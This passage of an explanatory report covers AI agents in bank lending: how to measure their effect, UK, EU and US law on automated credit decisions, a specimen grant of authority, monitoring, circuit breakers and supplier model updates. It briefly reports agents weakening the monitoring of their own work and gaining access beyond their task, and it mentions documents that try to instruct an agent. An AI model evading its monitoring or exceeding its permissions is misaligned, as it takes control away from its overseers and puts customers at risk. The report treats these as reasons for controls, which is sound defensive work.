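The Cambridge Centre surveyed each firm once and warns against treating correlations as causes. Among firms that reported higher profits from AI, 39% had deployed agents beyond the pilot stage, compared with 18% of firms that reported no change. If pilots are included, the gap narrows to 65% against 54%. Agents might have raised profits, but profitable firms can also better afford agents, and managers who championed an AI project may be inclined to credit it with success.

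The same problem would arise if firms with agents automated more of their decisions. In the Cambridge survey, 34% of the firms that were more advanced in AI had deployed agents beyond the pilot stage, compared with 17% of the others. Firms that already automate a lot seem to find it easier to adopt agents, so a simple comparison would count earlier automation as an effect of agents. Agents and automation may also have a common cause. For example, a new chief executive who wants to cut costs might buy agents and also raise the limit below which the firm relies on the old scorecard alone.

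Results from test programmes concern speed and accuracy. In a Hong Kong Monetary Authority programme, 20 banks and 14 technology companies tested 27 uses of AI, more than 60% of which explored agents. An agent for risk analysis cut query times by 95%, and a system for detecting fraud in identity checks shortened account opening by about 40%, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. The article mentions no comparison group. More importantly for automation, an analyst who gets an answer in one minute instead of 20 may still make the same decisions.

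Comparing one bank before and after it introduced an agent would be better, but other things, such as the mix of large and small applications, change at the same time. A comparison with similar branches that have not yet received the agent would remove much of the resulting error:

$$\text{effect} = (A_1 - A_0)_{\text{agent}} - (A_1 - A_0)_{\text{no agent}}$$

Here $A_0$ is the automated share before the agent was deployed and $A_1$ is the share afterwards. If the automated share rose from 60% to 72% in branches with the agent and from 60% to 67% in the others, the estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of branches would have followed the same trend without the agent. That assumption is doubtful if the bank chose its most enthusiastic branches to get the agent first.

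### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Choosing the branches at random would remove that doubt. Lenders accepted random assignment in Costello, Down and Mehta's experiment with adjustable credit assessments. To measure the effect of agents, a bank would have to give them to some teams of loan officers and not to others.

It would also have to vary permissions separately. If a bank introduces an agent and abolishes officers' approval on the same day, automation will rise, but the bank could have abolished approval without an agent and let the scorecard decide. The bank could therefore divide its teams at random into four groups. Half the teams would get the agent, and within each half, some managers would have to keep the existing approval rules while others could change them. The invented figures below show what share of applications each group might settle without a person properly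 examining them.

| | Approval rules stay fixed | Managers may change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 60% | 63% |
| Agent | 62% | 71% |

With fixed rules, the agent adds two percentage points, presumably because some officers sign its proposals without reading them. When managers can change the rules, it adds eight, from 63% to 71%. Most of its effect would then come from managers being more willing to let a machine decide. A bank that compared only the old arrangement with the new one would attribute all 11 points to the agent.

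The bank would need a fixed list of the kinds of decisions it already made, so that new ones, such as monthly overdraft reviews, did not inflate the result. It would also have to use second reviews to detect approvals given without real scrutiny, and report the automated share by value as well as by count, with a separate figure for refusals.

The bank should assign whole teams and not individual applications. An officer who sees the agent's work on some files may start to handle the others differently, or have more time for them. The cost is a much larger experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a bank with independent applications would need

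$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

in each group. Files from the same team tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. If a team handles $m$ files and the correlation between them is $r$, the bank must multiply $n$ by $1 + (m - 1)r$. With 100 files per team and a correlation of 0.05, that is a factor of about six, which means roughly 8,700 applications and 87 teams in each group. Only a large lender could manage this alone, though several smaller ones could pool their results.

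The experiment should last many months. Users of Anthropic's programming agent gave up manual approval gradually as they gained experience, and loan officers may do the same. A four-week trial would probably underestimate the effect.

One lender's results would not show whether agents had increased automation in insurance claims, debt collection or fraud, where the existing rules differ and staff have different information. A regulator could get a broader picture at lower cost by surveying firms. The Bank of England surveys firms about AI every two years. It could give them a fixed list of decisions, such as loan refusals and claim payments, and ask how many they made and how many of those a person examined. Two rounds of answers from the same firms would show whether the automated share had risen, but not whether agents were the cause.

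## What do law and financial supervisors require when an agent decides?

In Britain and the EU, an applicant rejected by a bank's software has rights that depend on whether anyone at the bank was meaningfully involved in the decision. Few of the relevant rules mention agents. Most are general rules on lending, personal data and management, and regulators spent much of 2026 explaining how they apply to agents.

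### Who is answerable

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent because AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission has confirmed (Mills, 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*). Responsibility therefore falls on the firm and, in British finance, on named individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in the areas it covers. If a bank's agent breaks lending rules, the FCA can pursue the manager in charge of lending as well as the bank. Mills thinks this usefully restrains firms racing to adopt AI, since a firm might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but its managers would still be personally accountable.

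The FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI agent whether they built it or bought it from a supplier, The Paypers reported. On 30 October 2026, the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal agents, which act for consumers. According to Legal 500, they said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

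The FCA expects senior managers to understand enough to challenge how their area uses AI, though they don't have to be experts on language models. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), it also considers it good practice for them to own the risks from the design stage. The board should set the firm's risk appetite and receive regular information on outcomes. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems when they emerged.

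The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less clear when an agent acts alone. Mills assessed the regime at each of the review's five levels of autonomy and found that it works well while people still make the decisions. Oversight becomes harder when a person only approves what the AI has prepared. If a person only observes, Mills expects firms to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. For example, the manager responsible for a credit agent that refuses loans on its own could not cite a loan officer's judgement on each application, so the evidence would have to come from the agent's limits, test results and monitoring. The FCA has not said how much of this evidence is enough.

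Data-protection law separately assigns responsibility to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Some AI developers have told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, that they are controllers only for developing and maintaining their products. The ICO prefers a broader reading, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), and a company may become a controller by setting an agent's permissions. A supplier that decides which customer records its credit agent opens could therefore share responsibility with the bank.

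Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent works for the customer. Suppose the bakery's owner has a personal agent that finds a lender, applies for the £40,000 and accepts the terms. The bank would need to establish that it was dealing with an agent and what the owner had authorised. The FCA has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the joint statement also raises the problem of how businesses will disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. The owner might not know that the agent's developer earns a commission from the lender the agent chose.

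The developer might also need the FCA's authorisation. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that at first only explains a household's spending and later helps with credit applications. That could make its provider a credit broker, even though the product's overall purpose is the same. The regulators therefore told ministers in November 2026 that they expect firms to reassess a personal agent both before launch and when they change it.

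### When a person must be involved

British law does not generally require a person to approve a loan or a refusal, but it gives people extra rights when nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision.

These rights come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions apply only to those taken on or after 5 February 2026. The previous law banned most such decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new approach as more permissive and led by safeguards. The new rules are in the *Rights of the data subject* chapter of the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection law. They apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and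 have a human look at it.

The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law makes the decision necessary and there is a substantial public interest. A credit agent that plans its own investigation could trigger this restriction by accident, because bank statements can show payments to a clinic or a church.

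The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision. For human involvement to be meaningful under the guidance, the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must come before the decision takes effect. The ICO expects such a review for every decision about a person, so it is not enough to make occasional spot checks or to have designed the system.

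On this reading, a decision that an officer signs without properly examining it still counts as solely automated. In the earlier example, officers properly examined only 40 of 1,000 requests. If all the applicants were individuals, the other 960 decisions, which make up the agent's effective autonomy, would count as solely automated. The random second reviews that a bank needs to estimate its error rate would not reduce this number unless they took place before the decisions took effect, and even then they would cover only the sampled files.

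The legal safeguards depend on whether a system evaluates personal information and whether a person makes the decision, and have little to do with how sophisticated the software is. The ICO distinguishes between a system that evaluates personal information and one that applies a simple rule set by a person, such as rejecting a type of payment card. A credit scorecard has almost no autonomy, but it evaluates the applicant, so the safeguards apply if it refuses loans without anyone's involvement. They do not apply to an agent that plans a long investigation if an officer then examines the file and makes the decision.

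In October 2026, the ICO added that organisations must look at an agent's whole workflow. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not be meaningful, according to Legal 500. An officer who sees only the bakery's final affordability ratio of 1.41 has the authority to refuse the loan but lacks the information to question how the agent treated the oven repair. The officer's involvement is much more likely to be meaningful if they also see the original ratio and the invoice.

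Firms may not realise that their software is making the decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations*, many said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that often nobody was meaningfully involved. The employers had volunteered, and the findings didn't cover lending. Still, banks that describe their agents as "decision support" could easily make the same mistake, because reviewers readily defer to advice.

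In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

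In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real rather than formal authority. The case involved two separate companies, but the same reasoning could well apply to a bank whose officers nearly always follow their own agent's recommendation.

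### Review on request

After a solely automated decision, a British applicant can ask for what the ICO calls human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this from human involvement, which happens before the decision. The reviewer should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence from the applicant, and be able to change the result. The bank must act within a month, or three months if the request is complex, which may be too slow for a small business that needs the money urgently.

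Reviewing decisions only on request gives banks a financial reason to automate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications and refuses 300, and one in ten of the refused applicants asks for a review. If a review costs £20, the bank pays £600 for 30 reviews, whereas having an officer examine every file would cost £20,000. Even if contested files took five times as long, the reviews would cost only £3,000. But the other 270 refused applicants would get no review, and some of them may not know that the agent made a mistake.

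These rights belong to people, not companies, so the bakery might not have them. Refusing the loan is a decision about a person if the owner trades in their own name, but probably not if the bakery is a limited company. Even then, the owner could argue that it is if the agent also scored their personal credit history.

The statute is in force, but the ICO's criteria come from a draft and could change. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, the ICO's Malcolm (2026) says separate guidance on agents is due in spring 2027. Ministers can also define meaningful human involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

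### What must be explained

A refused applicant needs to know why they were refused to decide whether to challenge the decision. The ICO therefore expects an explanation of the particular decision, not just a general description of how the system works. For a loan, this might include which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The bank should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the result.

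Suppose the credit agent calculated the ratio of 1.16 and refused the bakery without investigating further. A useful explanation would give the average monthly surplus over twelve months (£1,150), the repayment (£995), and the bank's requirement that the surplus be at least 1.25 times the repayment. The owner could then point out the £3,000 repair and send the invoice. If the owner were told only that the business had failed an affordability assessment, they wouldn't know what to correct.

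The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the key points in the decision, including why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. A bank can easily keep this record for a scorecard. But an agent that plans might look for one-off costs in one applicant's statements and not in another's, so the bank would have to record what the agent investigated as well as its calculations.

American law requires lenders to explain credit refusals, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The rule also covers business credit, and firms with annual revenue of $1 million or less get much the same protection as consumers. A small incorporated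 bakery could therefore have a right to reasons in the United States that it would not have under UK data-protection law.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This standard is hard for an agent to meet because a language model asked why it refused a loan can write a plausible answer that had little to do with the refusal. The bank can more safely take the reasons from the recorded ratio and documents. It can also rerun the file with one fact changed. If adding the repair invoice turns a refusal into an approval, the repair cost affected the decision.

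Britain's Consumer Duty covers more than individual decisions. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including suitable products, fair value and communications they can understand. It would apply to a mortgage application, but probably not to a £40,000 business loan. The FCA accepts that a firm may be unable to explain a complex model in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Customers should still know when the firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

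The FCA also criticised firms that assumed customers would understand AI-generated text. The National Law Review reported that one firm did better by testing new wording for its complaint replies with a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

Mills expects the Duty to be harder to apply when an agent acts continuously. A customer might agree once to let an agent manage their savings, and the agent might then make thousands of small decisions. The original consent is weak evidence that the customer understands those decisions, and the customer could lose money before noticing. Customers probably wouldn't read an explanation of each transfer, so a bank may need to explain the overall results and ask for consent again when the agent's role changes.

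### What must be tested and reported

In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. It recommends that firms test outcomes for different groups of customers before deployment and monitor them afterwards. It also recommends stress-testing systems, keeping a fallback and maintaining an inventory of agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) emphasises that the examples are illustrative and create no new requirements. But a bank that ignored them would probably find it harder to argue that its managers had taken reasonable steps.

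The FCA does not regard human review as a substitute for testing. According to Lewis Silkin, it warned that review can give false comfort and become a box-ticking exercise. Mondaq explains that if officers keep correcting the same mistake, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it is used.

The FCA said that firms' incident reporting must also cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If the credit agent tried to pay out £40,000 without approval and the payment system blocked it, no customer would lose anything, but the attempt would be a near-miss. A bank that logged only completed payments would have no record of it to report. How much firms have to report will depend on where the FCA sets the threshold for "significant", since one wrong setting might cause an agent to make hundreds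 of harmless blocked attempts.

British banks must also plan for the failure of important services, which could include lending. They set a limit on how long each service can be disrupted and test whether they can stay within it. If many banks' agents run on one company's model, no bank can deal with the shared risk alone. The Treasury can designate such a supplier as a "critical third party", and the financial regulators then directly oversee the services it provides to the sector.

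Many supervisors treat an agent as a kind of model, meaning a quantitative system whose errors could cause losses. According to Addleshaw Goddard, British regulators consider that their existing guidance on model risk, SS1/23, already applies to AI. Mills doubts that traditional validation, which checks a model at one point in time, is enough for systems whose behaviour can change over time. In April 2026, by contrast, US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on model risk, issued in 2011, with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, though banks must still manage the risks of their agents.

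FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, warned in its annual oversight report of December 2025 that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended, and that their reasoning over many steps could be hard to audit. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses.

Singapore's proposals mention agents explicitly. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, under which they would keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much harm each use could do. A separate, voluntary government framework for all industries, published in January 2026, recommends human approval at important points in an agent's work. In India, the Reserve Bank published draft principles in August 2024 that would require lenders to have their credit models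 independently validated. The principles were written for credit models in general, so they would cover an agent's credit assessment more clearly than its emails or payments.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. An agent that lends only to companies would generally fall outside this category. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Lenders must assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

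### The credit agent under three arrangements

The table applies these duties to the credit agent, assuming that the bakery's owner is a sole trader in the UK.

| | Agent recommends | Agent acts with approval | Agent refuses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable | The bank and the responsible senior manager | The same | The same |
| Human part in the decision | An officer decides, and must examine the file for this to count | An officer must examine the file before the agent acts | None beforehand, but the owner can ask for a review |
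| Data-protection safeguards for automated decisions | Do not apply if the officer's part is meaningful | Do not apply to decisions the officer properly examines | Apply in full |
| Evidence the bank needs | What the officer saw and considered | The same, plus proof that the agent cannot act without approval | Test results, monitoring and the reasons for each refusal |

Banks tend to require human approval for actions that move money, so refusals often go unreviewed, a gap the middle column does not show. If an officer approves every loan but the agent's refusals go straight to applicants, the refusals are solely automated, and the safeguards apply to them. The bank would then have the most human control over approvals, which applicants are least likely to complain about.

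A change from one column to another should prompt a new legal assessment. Legal 500's article on Muse says that reducing human oversight, or giving an agent a new action or data source, can change how the law applies. If a bank stopped requiring officers to examine refusals, it would immediately have to start explaining those refusals and offering reviews, even if the model and its recommendations stayed the same.

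### Whether existing rules are enough

The FCA has said it is "not going to introduce new regulations for AI" (FOW, 2026) and will rely on its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the FCA was not seeking new powers either.

The argument for this approach is that the existing duties concern results, so they still apply when the technology changes. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, and a detailed rule for validating one of them might have been out of date before it took effect. Firms responding to the review mostly wanted to know how the current rules apply, and none asked for a change to senior managers' accountability. Their responses give the approach only limited support, because regulated firms seldom ask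 for stricter rules.

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see" approach of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury, arguing that it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. In March, the FCA committed to sharing examples of good and poor practice, which it published in October.

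A bank can learn from the examples what kind of testing and governance the FCA likes, which answers part of the criticism. But because the examples are not binding, the bank still cannot be sure its own arrangements are sufficient, and may find out only when the FCA investigates. Relying on results is also a problem when bad results are hard to see, as with wrongful loan refusals.

New rules could require lenders to record how long an officer spent on a file, or to have people review a random sample of refusals, without prescribing technology. Ministers could also use their power to define meaningful human involvement, which would settle whether an officer who approves eighty files in a morning meets the standard. But if the definition set a minimum reading time, officers might leave files open without reading them.

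The case for new rules is stronger for companies outside financial regulation. About 26% of people surveyed for the Mills Review trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse if they act on such advice. Mills recommended a review of which activities need authorisation, to finish within three to six months, and suggested that the FCA should eventually seek direct powers over some unregulated activities. The FCA has instead called on AI companies to add clear disclaimers. Rathi accepted that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move but thought that was for society and Parliament to decide.

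A disclaimer may be adequate when a chatbot explains what a mortgage is, but it does much less for someone whose agent has already taken out a loan. The FCA has said it will use its powers against firms that provide regulated services without authorisation. It also plans to work with industry and AI companies to develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Until that framework exists, a bank that receives a loan application from a customer's agent has to decide for itself what proof of the customer's permission to accept.

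## How do financial firms limit and monitor what their agents do?

A bank also needs a written record of what its own agents may do. An agent's delegated authority is what the firm allows it to do, for what amounts and under what conditions.

In November 2026, UK Finance published *Emerging good practice in responsible AI governance and architecture for UK financial services*, developed with the accountancy firm PwC. According to Legal 500, it identifies six challenges, including overseeing agents, managing suppliers and extending controls as AI use grows, and offers a range of practical approaches. Firms can also adapt their controls on trading algorithms. UK Finance's *Response to the Treasury Committee call for evidence on AI* (2025) lists checks before each trade, kill switches, ongoing monitoring and annual validation. Most of these would suit a credit agent, but annual validation is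 too infrequent when suppliers release new models every few months.

### Approval and the inventory

The FCA divides an AI system's life into scoping, design, testing, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation, National Law Review reports. A bank can avoid such gaps by entering each agent in its inventory at the scoping stage, before anyone builds it. The FSB's draft practices combine inventories with approvals and documents that cover the whole life cycle, according to Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*.

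The credit agent's inventory entry would list its owner, purpose, materiality rating, model version, tools, data sources and suppliers. The owner should be one named person with the power to stop the agent, because members of a team may each assume that somebody else is watching it. The bank can look for unregistered agents by comparing the inventory with the accounts and access keys in use on its systems.

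A materiality rating is not much help if every agent gets the same one. In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that firms often classify generative AI systems as high-risk, which makes it hard to match controls to risk. A firm could still rate each action separately, so that an agent needs fewer controls to read a statement than to make a loan.

### A specimen grant of authority

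The hypothetical grant of authority below covers the credit agent's first six months. The agent may approve small loans on its own, but officers decide on larger loans and all refusals.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Agent | The credit agent, with its own login and a recorded version of its model, tools and instructions |
| Owner | The head of small-business lending, by name, and a named deputy |
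| Customers | UK businesses with at least twelve months of statements at the bank |
| May do alone | Read the applicant's file, run calculations, request documents using approved wording, and draft memoranda. Approve a loan of up to £10,000 if the monthly surplus, without adjustments, is at least 1.25 times the repayment |
| Needs an officer's approval | Any other loan, every refusal, and any other message to a customer |
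| Must not do | Change its own permissions, limits, logs or monitoring; change a customer's bank details; open files unrelated to an application; create other agents |
| Total limits | £10,000 in twelve months to any business and its connected companies; £50,000 a day to all customers |
| Must hand over | Files with missing or conflicting documents, or with text that tries to instruct the agent |
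| Evidence | Keep every document, tool result, calculation, message and approval for six years after a refusal or the end of a loan |
| Checks | An officer who has not seen the agent's decision reassesses one in four of the loans it made alone |
| Stopping | The owner, deputy or duty manager can stop the agent at any time. Lending stops automatically if the agent reaches the daily limit or attempts a forbidden action, or if logging fails |
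| Expiry | After six months, or as soon as the model, tools, instructions or data sources materially change |

The agent would refer the bakery's request to an officer both because £40,000 is over the limit and because the bakery passes the affordability test only with the £3,000 adjustment. A shop that wanted £8,000 over four years at the same interest rate would repay about £199 a month. If its monthly surplus were £300, the ratio would be 1.51, and the agent could make the loan without human approval.

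The limit on connected companies stops an owner from splitting a £40,000 request between four companies. The daily limit contains the damage from a fault. If nobody notices the fault for $t$ working days and the daily limit is $C$, the most the agent can wrongly lend is

$$W = C \times t$$

With a daily limit of £50,000 and a review every 20 working days, a faulty agent could lend up to £1 million before the fault is caught. If live monitoring catches the fault within a day, the maximum is £50,000. A bank with slow monitoring therefore needs a lower limit. The formula covers only money lent. A daily lending limit does not limit wrongful refusals, so the grant sends all refusals to an officer.

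### Enforcing the grant

The agent needs its own login. If it used an officer's, it would have all of the officer's permissions, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them had taken an action. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits. In this case, the payment program would recalculate the affordability ratio from the bank's own records and check the totals before releasing any money.

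According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's September 2026 review of AI and cyber security describes similar controls, including limits on a model's permissions and on access to sensitive systems. Agents can need such limits even for harmless tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that agents have gained access to sensitive systems and data while pursuing legitimate aims.

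Banks commonly have one employee propose a payment and another approve it. To keep this separation when an agent proposes payments, the bank must block the agent's login from recording approvals and must not give the agent a browser in which an officer is logged in. A second agent running on the same model would be a poor approver, because it could make the same mistake as the first. If the head of lending has a sales target, someone in the risk department should set the agent's limits instead.

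### The verifiability gap

Besides limiting what an agent can do, the bank must be able to account for what the agent has done. The bank needs to keep more evidence as the agent's authority grows, and keeping too little leaves the verifiability gap that Han describes.

If the credit agent only collects the bakery's statements, the bank needs to keep them. If it recommends a loan, the bank also needs a record of what the officer saw and why the officer agreed. If it acts with approval, the bank needs proof that the officer approved that particular loan before the agent acted. If it acts alone, no officer can explain the decision later, so the bank must be able to reconstruct it from the records. The amount of evidence needed also depends on who asks and how long after the decision they ask. A supervisor may accept a technical log that the bakery's owner would not understand.

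Han distinguishes explaining a decision, which means tracing it to the facts and rules that actually produced it, from reproducing it, which means rebuilding the process. A bank can do much to keep its decisions explainable by saving the right records, but reproducing a decision may require an old version of a model that belongs to a supplier.

Han also derives a minimum for what the bank must keep:

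$$H(B) \geq H(T \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $B$ is the set of saved records, $T$ is the process that led to the decision, and $Y$ is the decision. Suppose an approval could have come about in four equally likely ways, such as an ordinary pass or an adjustment for a repair. The records must then hold at least $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to show which one it was. That is very little data, but it must include the details that distinguish the four ways. Ten thousand pages of logs that left out the adjustment would meet the minimum and still not show how the approval came about.

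Firms can easily lose the data they need when several agents work in sequence. One agent might read the bakery's invoice and pass on only the instruction to "exclude £3,000 of repairs". If the bank saved only the last agent's memo, nobody could check later whether the invoice supported the exclusion.

A bank can close the gap between an agent's authority and the evidence about its decisions by giving the agent less authority, keeping better records, or preserving the old system so that the bank can rerun a decision. Han predicts that firms will stop granting agents more authority when they lack the evidence to support it, even if the models continue to improve. That seems plausible for loan refusals, which applicants and supervisors may question, but a firm might grant the authority anyway where nobody asks for evidence.

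Requiring decisions to be reproducible can also be excessive. Banks have never been able to reproduce a loan officer's thinking, and they have managed with recorded reasons. Han's definition allows for this, because the standard for a decision may require an explanation, reproduction or both. For most small loans, an accurate record of the facts and calculations is probably enough.

### Monitoring and stopping an agent

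British firms seem to control AI more tightly before they deploy it than after. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk, according to Lewis Silkin. Many reported human approval and reviews before deployment, but significantly fewer reported ongoing monitoring and periodic review. The FCA also found that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, The Paypers reports. This is a particular weakness with agents, because policies and launch reviews cannot detect faults that first appear months after deployment.

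Live monitoring compares what the agent is doing now with what it normally does. The credit agent described earlier handed over 2.2% of the requests it could have settled alone. If that were still its true rate, the chance of no handovers in 200 requests would be

$$(1 - 0.022)^{200} \approx 1.2\%$$

Such a run might mean that the files were unusually simple, or that the agent had stopped recognising contradictory documents. The owner should find out the cause on the same day.

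Consistent results can also hide a failure. In one of Han's experiments, a single agent using a small model cleared some of eight money-laundering cases and escalated the others. A chain of forty agents using the same model escalated all eight. The chain's answers looked consistent because it had stopped distinguishing between the cases. A bank should therefore include a few test files with known and different answers in the agent's daily work.

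Staff may start to ignore alarms if there are too many, much as Knight Capital's staff overlooked the 97 emails about its faulty router. If a bank tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, about 18% of weeks will have at least one false alarm. The most serious events, such as an attempt to exceed a limit, should stop the agent automatically instead of triggering a message.

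OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, which is a good reason not to rely on one safeguard. Adding a second helps only if the two can fail separately. If each fails once in 100 cases, both fail together once in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but they may fail together once in 100 if the agent can switch off both with the same permission.

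Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium suggested in February 2026 that firms might need predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. For the credit agent, a circuit breaker could remove its login's permission to approve loans and send messages, which would work even if the agent failed to follow an instruction to stop. Some applicants might then have an approval but no money, so officers would need a list of unfinished cases and time to deal with them. Officers who normally decide 100 requests a month could not suddenly take over the agent's 900, and a manager who knew this might hesitate to stop the agent. The bank should rehearse a shutdown to find out how many requests its officers can handle.

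### When a supplier changes the model

A rented model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can retire an old version, remove a setting or update the model after the bank has approved the agent.

Han measured the effect of model updates by running 32 invented cases three times each on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which spanned 185 days. The cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in every case. Agreement then fell to 90.6%, with three of the 32 answers changed. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a stock instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases changed answers in different cases, so a bank that tracked only the overall rate of agreement would not have known which decisions to re-examine.

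The result comes from only a few invented cases, so it doesn't show how often real lending decisions would change. The new answers may also have been better than the old ones. But the bank's test results would still come from a model it no longer used.

Suppliers can also remove settings that help a firm reproduce an agent's decision. A bank might investigate complaints by rerunning files at a temperature of zero, where temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. It could not do this with Claude Opus 5, which rejects requests that set the temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, a fixed version of another rented model departed from its usual answer in one of 320 runs, while a small model on a local computer never did. Han treats the single departure as evidence that a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer, not as an estimate of how often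 answers change.

The bank's own changes can have a larger effect. Han replaced one agent with a chain of ten, keeping the same small model at a temperature of zero, and the two arrangements gave the same usual answer in only 16 of 32 cases. A bank that reorganises its agents this way should treat the existing grant as expired.

Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them. Members later pointed out that a system may contain several models that can change independently, and recommended testing both the parts and the whole. Contracts can help, and Lewis Silkin reports that firms are paying more attention to terms on model updates and audit rights. With enough notice, the bank could run the old and new versions on the same saved files and have officers examine every decision that changed.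 Its contract would need to keep the old version available until they had finished.

Firms say they know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Lewis Silkin reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. For these, Legal 500 reports, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank can't infer much about how a model treats a particular item, such as a bakery's repair bill, from an assurance about the model's general quality.

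The 77% figure may overstate firms' knowledge, since they assessed it themselves. A bank that builds an agent around another company's model may also understand its own code far better than the model that makes the recommendations.

When many banks rent the same model, one update can change all their agents at once. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of model-supplier relationships in the survey. Han found even greater concentration in older American mortgage software. In the six states with the most applications, two systems handled 78% to 90% of automated credit decisions each year from 2019 to 2023. These figures show that lenders already share systems on that scale, but not that any update has caused trouble at several lenders.

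### Widening, withdrawing and retiring authority

The FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents, according to The Paypers. Before launching an agent, a bank should set the conditions for giving it more authority, because managers who have grown used to the savings may later be tempted to relax those conditions.

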